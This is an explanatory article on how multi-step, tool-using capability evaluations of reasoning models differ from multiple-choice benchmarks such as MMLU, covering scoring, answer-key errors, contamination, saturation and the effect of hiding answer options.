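# How broad capability evaluations of reasoning models differ from question-answering benchmarks such as MMLU

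## What are MMLU and broad capability evaluations?

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a test for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It has about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Researchers led by Dan Hendrycks at UC Berkeley released it in September 2020, and for several years MMLU scores were among the figures developers quoted most often to show how much a new model knew. MMLU is a question-answering benchmark, meaning a test made up of separate questions with short answers that a grader can check against a key.

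A broad capability evaluation gives a model varied tasks from many fields. The tasks usually take several steps and often come with a folder of documents. Graders then score the memo, spreadsheet or message the model produces. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), for example, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurse practitioners and real estate brokers. Each task pairs a request with a finished piece of work by an experienced professional. Experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's without knowing which is which.

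### How MMLU works

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Some are practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use for postgraduate admissions, or for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Others were written for undergraduate courses or for readers of Oxford University Press books. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, medicine and accounting, with a few less conventional ones such as "global facts" and "moral scenarios". Some fields appear at two levels. For example, High School Psychology resembles the Advanced Placement exam, while Professional Psychology draws on practice questions for a licensing exam.

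The students gathered 15,908 questions. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five per subject as worked examples and 1,540 for tuning. They report 14,079 test questions, though a later audit of the released files found 14,042. Every subject has at least 100 test questions.

Each question in such a benchmark is called an item. A typical item from College Biology describes a population in which 1 person in 400 has a cancer that affects only people with two copies of a recessive gene variant. It asks what share of the population carries one copy and stays healthy, assuming Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium (roughly, that people mate at random). The options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400. If q is the frequency of the variant, then q² = 1/400, so q = 1/20, and the normal variant has frequency p = 19/20. Carriers make up 2pq = 2 × 19/20 × 1/20 = 38/400 of the population, so the last option is correct.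 The wrong options are called distractors, and here they are all quantities that appear in this calculation: 1/400 is the share of people with the disease, 20/400 is q, and 19/400 is pq without the doubling.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, by giving it each question as text to continue. The prompt starts with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five example questions with their options and correct letters. It then gives the test question and ends with "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, so the tester takes whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" has the highest probability as the model's answer, and the model doesn't write any reasoning or explanation. In the biology item, a model that gave D a probability of 0.40 and each other letter less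 would earn the same point as one that gave D 0.99.

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The headline average pools the questions from all subjects, so a subject with many questions counts more than one with 100. Random guessing gives 25%. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the three smaller versions scored near chance. By mid-2024, several leading models scored about 88%.

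MMLU's four-option format was a compromise that made the test simple to score. Other researchers had proposed that evaluation should move to text that models write themselves, but Hendrycks and colleagues replied that such text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric. Unlike earlier benchmarks, which came with large training sets of similar questions, MMLU has almost no training questions, because they wanted to measure what a model had already learned from pretraining, the first phase of training on huge amounts of general text.

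### One professional task, from request to grade

A broad capability evaluation is made up of tasks, each of which is one piece of work with its own instructions, materials and grading rule. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 130 tasks from healthcare and finance, describes a fund accounting task in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

The request is a few sentences long and reads like a message from a busy colleague. A new client's first fund reports are due today, and the model should go through the attached files, say whether anything stops the reports from going out as they are, and write a short memo. The 13 files are the firm's rules on which price source takes precedence, its register of approved brokers, a recap of broker quotes, five files of prices and exchange rates, three reports from the accounting system, and two emails.

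The pack contains a large error that the request does not mention. Someone typed ten share prices into the system by hand from Bloomberg screens. The screen for a company called Nerovexa gives the price in "ZAr", South African cents, but the typed table in the email has "ZAR", which means rand. The price went into the accounts as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To open these files it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, files, memory and a loop of actions. Finley and colleagues place the model in a sealed computing environment with a terminal, a file editor and a task tracker, but no web search. The model issues a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model generates its next command based on that output. The attempt ends when the model replies with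 text and no command, or when it reaches 1,000 turns or six hours.

Grading follows a rubric, which for this task is a list of 20 criteria, each marked separately. The memo must identify that the screen quotes cents, put the overstatement at about $25.7 million (anything from $25.5 million to $25.9 million is acceptable), and recommend holding the reports until someone corrects the position. Some criteria guard against false alarms. For example, a memo loses a mark if it treats a recent stock split, which the accounts handle correctly, as a reason to hold the reports. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, applies the rubric. The judge here, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, works in the same environment, opens the memo, recalculates figures where needed, and returns a yes or no with evidence for each criterion. An attempt passes only if it meets all 20.

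OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed because it missed the $25.7 million error. It found two smaller departures from the pricing rules, which together understated the fund by $132,000, and recommended holding the reports, but it said it had found no other obstacle. If the same case had been a multiple-choice question about whether the reports should go out today, GPT-5.6 Sol would have answered "no" and been marked correct.

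### Five properties that vary separately

Descriptions of MMLU as "broad" or "hard", and of work-based tests as "realistic", combine several properties that can vary independently. Breadth is the number of fields a test covers. Difficulty is how much knowledge or skill a correct answer requires. Answer format is what the model submits, which may be a multiple-choice letter or something much larger. *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, in The Decoder, describes a GDPval task that calls for a 3D model of a test bench and a slide presentation. The number of dependent steps is how many actions or inferences must succeed in sequence, each relying on earlier results. Access to tools is whether the model can open files, run code or search while it works.

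Two collections from 2022 broadened testing but changed its other properties much less. BIG-bench brought together more than 200 sets of problems from some 450 researchers, on subjects including chess and guessing film titles from emoji. Its contributors looked for problems that models of the day could not solve, but most of the problems are short prompts with a short answer. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, a group at Stanford University defined 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a domain and a language, and seven categories of metric, so that a model's accuracy would appear next to its fairness or efficiency. The group measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. HELM thus recorded much more about each answer than MMLU had, but the answers were still mostly letters, labels and short passages of text. MMLU was itself one of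 the scenarios. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes HELM-lite, a reduced version whose ten scenarios still include MMLU and also cover law, medicine, translation and mathematics.

Humanity's Last Exam (2025) is a harder test, with questions in more than 100 academic subjects that specialists wrote to be at the limit of expert knowledge. Most questions require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice. A question may take years of study to understand and a page of derivation to solve, but the grader still compares one short answer with a key, so the test remains a question-answering benchmark despite its breadth and difficulty. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) groups it with MMLU as a test in the style of an academic exam.

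Agent suites, which test a model that acts through a harness, changed the remaining properties. For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers built 33 simulated projects, with an average of 166 files each, and wrote 480 tasks to carry out inside them. The model has 63 tools for actions such as reading mail, editing spreadsheets and running code, and it may take up to 250 steps. The average number of steps ranged from 19 to 92, depending on the model.

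| Test | Breadth | Difficulty | Answer format | Dependent steps | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 subjects | Elementary to professional exams | One letter | Few | None |
| BIG-bench | Over 200 sets of problems | Mixed, aimed beyond the models of 2022 | Mostly a letter or short text | Mostly few | Mostly none |
| HELM | 16 core scenarios | Mixed | Letter, label or short text | Few | None |
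| Humanity's Last Exam | Over 100 academic subjects | Specialist | Short exact answer or letter | Few to many, all within the model's reasoning | None in the standard setting |
| APEX-Agents | Three professions | One to two hours of expert work | Message or file | Often dozens | 63 in most projects |

APEX-Agents covers far fewer fields than MMLU, and some of its tasks require only a short answer. One task is to report a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, and 92 of the 480 tasks have a single criterion. The answer to the price-earnings task could appear in a question-answering benchmark, but to reach it the model has to find the valuation model among the project's files, take the implied share price from it, find the earnings per share in the right set of annual accounts, and divide. The two kinds of test therefore overlap somewhat, and the need for tools and for steps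 that depend on one another often distinguishes them better than the length of the answer does.

In a task with dependent steps, an early mistake can spoil the later ones, whereas a mistake on one MMLU question doesn't affect the next. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bookkeeping work, gives an example in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a law firm had recorded costs it paid on behalf of clients. Over 19 turns and 41 tool calls, the model read the ledger and retrieved the relevant bills, but it never opened the addendum that governed which of those costs the firm could recover. It then took a zero balance in the client costs account as a sign that nothing needed correcting, when the balance was zero partly because $23,500 of attorney fees had been recorded in the wrong account. Its final message met 11 of 24 criteria and missed the error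 that the accountants had built the task around.

### Why reasoning models made the distinction matter

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was the first in wide use. The original MMLU procedure doesn't suit such models because it takes the first letter after "Answer:" and leaves no room for working. Testers now usually let the model write first and then extract its final choice. In the biology item, for example, the model can write down q = 1/20 and use it in later steps.

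Writing out intermediate steps helps models most in the subjects where GPT-3 was weakest. Nine of GPT-3's ten worst MMLU subjects were scientific or technical subjects that rely on mathematics or calculation, and it scored higher on College Medicine (47.4%) than on Elementary Mathematics (29.9%). Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that it learned facts more easily than procedures. Once models could work through procedures in writing, short exam problems became much less useful for distinguishing between strong models.

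The same habit of working in steps makes a model more useful inside a harness, where it can plan, call a tool, read the result and revise the plan. Patwardhan and colleagues ran two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5, on GDPval at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found that the models produced better work with more effort. Researchers would have learned little from giving GPT-3 tests with long chains of dependent steps, because it would have failed them, but they began to be able to use such tests to compare later models.

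Exam scores and task results can differ widely within one profession, such as accounting. Benchek and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4, in 2023, averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting exams when the prompt included ten worked examples. On their own 160 tasks in 2026, the best of nine much newer models met 56.4% of the criteria on average, and none of the nine completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly on all eight attempts. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because they chose simulated companies for the benchmark on whose tasks three leading models had scored low. Still, a lack of accounting knowledge doesn't explain the failures well. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models, and none came from misusing a tool. Most were failures of reasoning. Models repeatedly retrieved the correct documents, often computed the correct intermediate figures,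 and then applied the wrong basis to them in later steps.

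## What does an MMLU score measure?

An MMLU score combines answers to very different questions. The biology item about carriers of a recessive gene takes a short calculation, while many others require recalling a fact from the training text. Hendrycks and colleagues expected models to need both extensive knowledge and problem-solving ability to do well. One percentage can describe both abilities if models that are better at one are always better at the other. Otherwise, two models with the same score may have different strengths, and the score depends more on whichever ability more of the questions require.

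### One ability or two

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, studied this question using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers together. A percentage score counts every item equally, but item response theory uses the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. It treats an item as hard if only strong models get it right, and a model as strong if it gets hard items right. The data came from a public Hugging Face leaderboard and covered 1,000 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and 14,042 items, or about 14 million answers.

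Their two-parameter model gives the probability P that a particular model answers a particular item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If b = 0 and a = 1, models with abilities of 1 and −1 have chances of 73% and 27%. If a = 2, their chances are 88% and 12%, so the item separates them more clearly. Ability and difficulty share one scale, on which the 1,000 models ranged from −2.02 to 3.14 and the items from −5.00 to 7.12. The difficulty estimates are stable. When Paquin and Jain randomly split the models into two groups of 500 and estimated difficulty separately in each, the two sets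 of estimates had a correlation of 0.992.

They then divided the items into two groups, following a classification that MMLU's designers had made in 2020. The first group has 3,153 items in 19 subjects from science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and the second has 10,889 items in the remaining 38 subjects. They assumed that STEM items generally require more step-by-step reasoning and the others more recall of facts. They acknowledge exceptions in both directions. College Biology is a STEM subject with a lot to memorise, and Formal Logic is in the non-STEM group although it requires chains of inference.

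Paquin and Jain estimated two abilities for each model, one for each group of items, and found a correlation of 0.965 between them. A simpler check, which compared scores on equally large sets of items from each group and corrected for measurement error, gave 0.977. Both correlations are very high but reliably below 1, the value for a single shared ability. Using two abilities instead of one also improved predictions of held-out answers, but only by 243.6 nats (a unit of log-probability) over 703,696 answers. That is about 0.0003 nats per answer, so the second ability hardly helps to predict whether a given model will get a given item right.

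The difference matters more to someone choosing a model from the top of a ranking. Of the 50 models with the best total scores, 46 were also in the top 50 on the non-STEM items, but only 39 were in the top 50 on the STEM items. Someone choosing a model for scientific work from the overall top 50 would therefore miss 11 of the 50 models with the best STEM scores, or 22%. Much of this displacement isn't specific to science. Any smaller test changes a ranking somewhat, and random sets of items as large as the STEM group displaced 14.4% of the top 50. Random groups of 19 whole subjects displaced 22.4%. Paquin and Jain accept that the 22% shows the effect of relying on the total score and isn't independent evidence that STEM ability is separate.

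### Does MMLU mainly measure retrieval?

Paquin and Jain conclude that the total score primarily reflects how well a model retrieves facts, rather than how well it reasons. Their data support the weaker claim that the total is weighted towards non-STEM items, which make up 78% of the test. They did not measure retrieval directly, so their conclusion depends on treating the non-STEM items as a stand-in for recall. STEM and non-STEM ability also have a correlation of 0.965, so a score weighted towards one is still a very good guide to the other. For 83.5% of the models, the two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other.

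Paquin and Jain also examined what makes an item hard. They computed nine features from the wording of each question, including the length of its chain of logical operations, the rarity of its words and the share of words that belong to names. Items with more named entities were harder in STEM subjects, but names made no difference in other subjects. Only this contrast remained significant under the strictest of their statistical corrections. Together, the nine features explained 3.57% of the variation in difficulty across the test. A language model given each item with its options could explain about 13%, and so could the name of the subject alone. Most of the variation in how hard MMLU items are for models can't be predicted from their text, so the features can't show whether the difficulty comes from remembering or reasoning.

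Paquin and Jain also report that stronger models lose more accuracy than weaker ones as STEM questions require deeper reasoning. The first version of this result was almost entirely an artefact. Weak models score near the 25% expected from guessing whatever the question, so they have little accuracy left to lose. Simulated data with no real effect produced a stronger correlation (−0.90) than the actual data (−0.77). Paquin and Jain then switched to a logistic formula in which the chance of a correct answer can't fall below 25%, and a small effect remained. They estimate that if an average model and a clearly stronger one each start with a 62.5% chance of answering a question correctly, one standard deviation of extra reasoning depth lowers the average model's chance to about 57% and the stronger model's to about 55%.

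The choice of models affects the correlation too. The models ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, and across such a wide range, larger models are better at nearly everything. Height and vocabulary, though distinct, are correlated in the same way among children aged 3 to 15. The two abilities may be less closely correlated among models of similar strength. Qwen2-72B, which Paquin and Jain describe as tuned for reasoning, scored 0.88 standard deviations higher on the STEM side than on the other, compared with a typical gap of about 0.2. All the models were open-weight, and the newest families Paquin and Jain name, such as Llama-3 and Qwen2, came out before OpenAI's o1. Their results therefore don't show how far the two abilities separate in today's reasoning models.

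### What written steps add

A more direct way to find out how much reasoning a test requires is to have the same model answer it twice, once immediately and once after writing out its steps (chain of thought). *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) did this with 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain from written steps came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. On the other items, models did about as well when they answered immediately.

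The same pattern held outside MMLU. In 110 earlier papers that compared answering with and without written steps, the steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In all other categories together, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Sprague and colleagues traced the gains mainly to execution. Models could often turn a problem into a plan, such as a short program, without writing out the solution, but they needed the written steps to keep track of intermediate results as they carried out the plan. A Python interpreter executed the same plans more reliably than the models did.

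Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro*, a version of MMLU meant to require more of this kind of work. They first ran eight small open-weight models on MMLU and discarded every question that more than four of them got right, which removed 5,886 of 13,937 questions. The share removed was highest in business (60%) and lowest in mathematics (16%), so the filter itself shifted the test towards calculation. They then added problems from a website of worked STEM exercises and from two existing collections, TheoremQA and SciBench. They used GPT-4-Turbo to extract short answers and to write more distractors, which increased the usual number of options from four to ten.

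Generated distractors can turn out to be correct, so the last stage was a review by human experts, who were helped by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in looking for such cases. Among the questions that came from MMLU, the review found 1,953 supposedly wrong options that were right, along with 350 wrong answers in the key. The finished test has 12,032 questions in 14 fields and an average of 9.47 options per question. Wang and colleagues compared direct answers with written steps on both tests:

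| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with steps | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

GPT-4o had little room to improve on MMLU, but that does not fully explain why writing out its reasoning steps helped so little there. Doing so reduced its mistakes by about 12% on MMLU, compared with about 41% on MMLU-Pro. Llama-3-8B had plenty of room to improve on MMLU, yet it did worse with the steps than without them.

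Wang and colleagues changed the questions and the number of options together, so we can't separate the two effects from the table. The new questions probably account for much of the difference. For example, 93% of the engineering questions in MMLU-Pro come from the website of worked exercises, and many need long derivations. Sprague and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, too, most of the gain came from items with an equals sign. MMLU-Pro also tests knowledge as well as reasoning. When experts examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on it, they attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation errors.

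These comparisons provide better evidence than the audit does that most MMLU items test knowledge. They don't show that the items require only retrieval, because a model can combine two facts internally before it produces its first letter. The models were also ordinary ones prompted to think step by step, and Sprague and colleagues suggested that models trained more heavily to do so might benefit on a wider range of questions.

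### Errors in the answer key

On some MMLU questions, a model must match a wrong answer to earn the point. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024), 14 experts rechecked 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, tracing them to their original sources where possible. They found errors of some kind in more than 9% of these 5,700 questions, which are called MMLU-Redux. Because the sample weights small and large subjects equally, Gema and colleagues reweighted it and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

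The errors include unclear questions, garbled options, questions with no right option or several, and wrong answer keys. When a College Chemistry question ran over several lines in the source, part of it could become option A, and the last option was lost. One Econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In Formal Logic, one formula is marked correct and another that differs only by a redundant pair of brackets is marked wrong. Virology had the highest error rate, with errors in 57% of its sampled questions and a wrong answer key in about a third of the sample.

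Gema and colleagues argue that such errors change which model looks best. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in Virology on the original questions, with 57%, and joint first on the error-free ones, with 93%. A model that knows the subject loses marks when the answer key is wrong, which explains the higher score. The change in rank is much less informative, because only 43 of the 100 sampled Virology questions were free of errors, and the models in fifth place, with 91%, answered just one fewer correctly than Llama.

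Paquin and Jain's difficulty estimates give the re-annotation some independent support. The items the experts had flagged were much harder for the 1,000 models than the rest, with an average difficulty of 1.86 against −0.10, as one would expect if many of the answer keys are wrong. Removing the flagged items left the differences between STEM and other subjects in place. The errors matter most near the top of the scale, where disagreement with faulty keys may account for much of the gap between a strong model's score and 100%.

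### Contamination

MMLU is unusually exposed to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Its questions came from free web pages, so the training data may include a question and its answer from the original page even if the developer excluded every copy of the benchmark.

Questions with wrong answer keys can help detect memorisation, because a model that works out the true answer will usually be marked wrong, while one that has memorised the key will be marked right. Gema and colleagues found that models did worse on faulty items in most of the subjects they compared, but about as well or better in Professional Law and Formal Logic. They suggest that the models may have learned these items in pretraining. The evidence is only suggestive, because the faulty items also include unclear questions with usable keys. For example, a law question may not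 say that it is about the United States but may still have an answer that most readers would guess.

Paquin and Jain compared older models, such as Llama-2 and Falcon, with newer ones. If the newer models had memorised certain items, those items should have become easier relative to the others. The two groups' estimates of item difficulty had a correlation of 0.83, below the maximum of about 0.97 that measurement error allowed. So some items did become relatively easier, but the cause could be better training in mathematics rather than leaked answers. Neither study yields an estimate of how many points contamination adds to a typical score.

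### Saturation

The best score in the original 2020 experiments was 48.9%, by UnifiedQA. This model beat GPT-3 despite being much smaller, and its developers had trained it further on other question-answering datasets. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, but progress was slow for more than a year afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the leading models of early and mid-2024 scored between 86% and 87%, with GPT-4o slightly higher. By January 2025 the best models had passed 90%.

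Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%. They used 95th-percentile scores on the underlying exams where these were available and educated guesses elsewhere, so the figure represents a team of strong specialists, each answering questions in their own field. People without special training, recruited online, scored 34.5%.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. MMLU has some 14,000 questions, so the random error in a score of 88% is only about 0.3 points, and a one-point lead would be meaningful if everything else were equal. But Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable wordings of the prompt and found that a model's MMLU score typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and by as much as 11. The leading models differed by less than that. On MMLU-Pro, the typical variation was about 2 points, and GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo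 by 9 points, compared with 1 point on MMLU.

MMLU-Pro now leaves little room for improvement too. Its top scores are about 91%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Codesota. The independent tester Artificial Analysis includes neither MMLU nor MMLU-Pro among the nine tests in its current index of model intelligence, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It still uses Global-MMLU-Lite, a translated and shortened version of MMLU, to compare how well a model works across languages. That test has about 400 four-option questions in each of 16 languages, including English, Chinese, Yoruba and Burmese.

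### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, directed by Dan Hendrycks, and the data company Scale AI responded to saturation by keeping the question format and making the questions much harder. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and graduate degree holders. A $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. About 41% of the 2,500 public questions are in mathematics. One non-mathematics question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

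Humanity's Last Exam, by Phan and colleagues, excludes questions that a quick internet search could answer. Of its questions, 24% are multiple-choice with at least five options, and 14% include an image that the model needs to answer. Phan and colleagues keep a further set of questions private to check whether models have merely learned the public ones.

Contributors had to try each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and two rounds of expert review reduced them to the final set. The first scores were low, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is partly responsible and warn against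 reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

The filter also let errors through. If the models answered correctly and the contributor's answer was wrong, the question counted as one the models couldn't solve, and only the reviewers could keep it out of the exam. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's organisers partly replicated the finding and started a regularly updated version of the exam. In September 2026 they released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Half of these test reasoning and half test knowledge, a division MMLU doesn't make.

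Accuracy on such a test doesn't show whether a model's confidence is justified. Like most benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam gives no credit for "I don't know", as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Phan and colleagues therefore also asked each model to state its confidence from 0% to 100%. A well-calibrated model would be right on half the questions where it stated 50%. All eight models they first tested had calibration errors above 70%, so they were usually very confident in their wrong answers. The exam's question filter probably inflated these errors, because it selected questions that models of that generation got wrong, including ones they got wrong confidently.

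Scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) rose quickly, but not as fast as Phan and colleagues thought possible when they wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. In June 2025 all reported scores were below 30%, and on 1 May 2026 Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Scale AI's leaderboard with 46.4%. On HLE-Diamond, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 80.2%, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. The jump from 46% to 80% reflects both better models and a different set of questions. Removing wrong answers from an answer key also raises the scores of models that know the right ones, even if the models haven't improved.

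HLE-Diamond still separates the leading models by several points, and Artificial Analysis gives it a weight of 10% in its index. Phan and colleagues expected a high score to demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers. They did not expect it, by itself, to demonstrate the ability to do research independently, because the exam contains structured academic problems and no open-ended work.

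## How much does the answer format change the score?

Each MMLU question lists the correct answer alongside three wrong ones, but a user with a real question has no such list. Several research groups have given models the same questions with and without the options, and scores often fall by 20 to 40 points without them. The fall is hard to interpret because removing the options changes how models solve the questions and how graders mark the answers, and some questions no longer make sense.

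### Choosing an answer and producing one

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) uses sets to describe the difference between answer formats. For a question Q, let A be the set of correct answers in every acceptable wording. A model that sees only Q writes a response R, and the grader has to decide whether R belongs to A. This can be difficult to automate because A may be large. For a biology question about carriers of a recessive gene, A includes "38/400", "19/200", "9.5%" and "0.095".

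In a multiple-choice test, the model sees the question with one correct answer and several wrong ones, and it earns the point only by picking the correct one. This makes grading trivial, but the model only has to tell a right answer from a few wrong ones, which may take less knowledge than finding a right answer.

In the biology item, the exact share of carriers is 2pq. Someone who remembers that p is close to 1 for a rare variant might use 2q as a shortcut and get 1/10, or 40/400. The closest option is 38/400, so the rough calculation earns the point. Someone who remembers only that healthy carriers far outnumber people with the disease can rule out 1/400 and guess among the other three options.

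### Answering without the question

A model can also sometimes pick the right option from the options alone, using what is called a choice-only shortcut. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer without seeing the question. On questions it had not trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%.

The margin over chance was about 14 points on MMLU and 31 on MMLU-Pro, despite MMLU-Pro's extra options. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the larger margin comes from the distractors GPT-4-Turbo wrote for MMLU-Pro, since a classifier can learn to tell generated options from original ones. Shortcuts are also difficult to filter out. The trained model scored 87% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of it.

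These results show that the cues exist, but an ordinary model may not use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored just 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models without that training on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, the grade-school science test ARC and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. All the models did better than chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Written reasoning improved these scores in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, compared with 25 when the models could also see the question.

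One ARC question asks which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the options, picked the engine, the correct answer, because the other three belong in a kitchen. With a gas stove in place of the engine, the model picked the glass bottle.

Other successes required some knowledge of the subject. Models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or guessed the missing question and answered that. When models guessed the question on MMLU, the guess matched the original in 77% of the successful attempts and 13% of the failed ones. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question doesn't always indicate a flaw in the test or the model. They treat the models' written reasoning as only soft evidence, since it may not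 reflect how a model reached its answer. Even a model that infers the question skilfully is using clues that a user wouldn't supply.

### Matching free answers to a reference

Researchers can remove these clues by hiding the options, but then they need another way to grade. In answer matching, one model gets only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. Humanity's Last Exam works this way. Grading without a reference answer is harder because the second model has to determine on its own whether the answer is right.

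Chandak and colleagues compared the methods on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. A program can check whether two mathematical expressions are equal, so they knew which free answers were truly correct. They measured agreement with this using Scott's π:

π = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of answers on which two gradings agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of answers and chance would give 50%, π is 0.8. The results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, were:

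| Grading method | Agreement with true correctness (π) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters, which compared each response with a reference answer, graded much more accurately than a 671-billion-parameter judge that had to solve the problem itself, because comparing two answers is easier. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice gave the wrong grade, the model had picked the right option but could not produce the right answer. Judging each option separately gave the model an overall score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often credited the wrong questions, so its agreement with the correct grades (π) was only 0.43.

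These figures come from one model on one kind of problem. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, have answers in ordinary language that a program can't check, so people graded responses from four leading models by hand. The best recent matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. More than half of the questions were discarded first, many because they were too vague without their options or had several right answers. That left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, with a larger share from STEM subjects than before.

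Changing the format also changed how the models ranked on these questions. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the companies behind the rising models had tuned them for chat, where users want free-form answers, but they didn't test this explanation. They also didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

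### Medical exams without the options

A larger comparison, in medicine, is *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks. Three use four-option questions: MedQA-USMLE from the US licensing exam, MedMCQA from Indian entrance exams, and MedBullets from practice cases for the later stages of the US exam. In the fourth, PubMedQA, the model answers a question about a research abstract with "yes", "no" or "maybe".

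Across the same twelve models and 2,576 questions, average accuracy fell from 82.3% with answer options to 50.9% without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal left out PubMedQA because hiding the words "yes", "no" and "maybe" doesn't make its questions open-ended. The other two models, which they reported separately, lost 27 and 30 points.

| Model | With options | Without options | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
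| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | −23.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | −28.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | −27.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | −37.6 |
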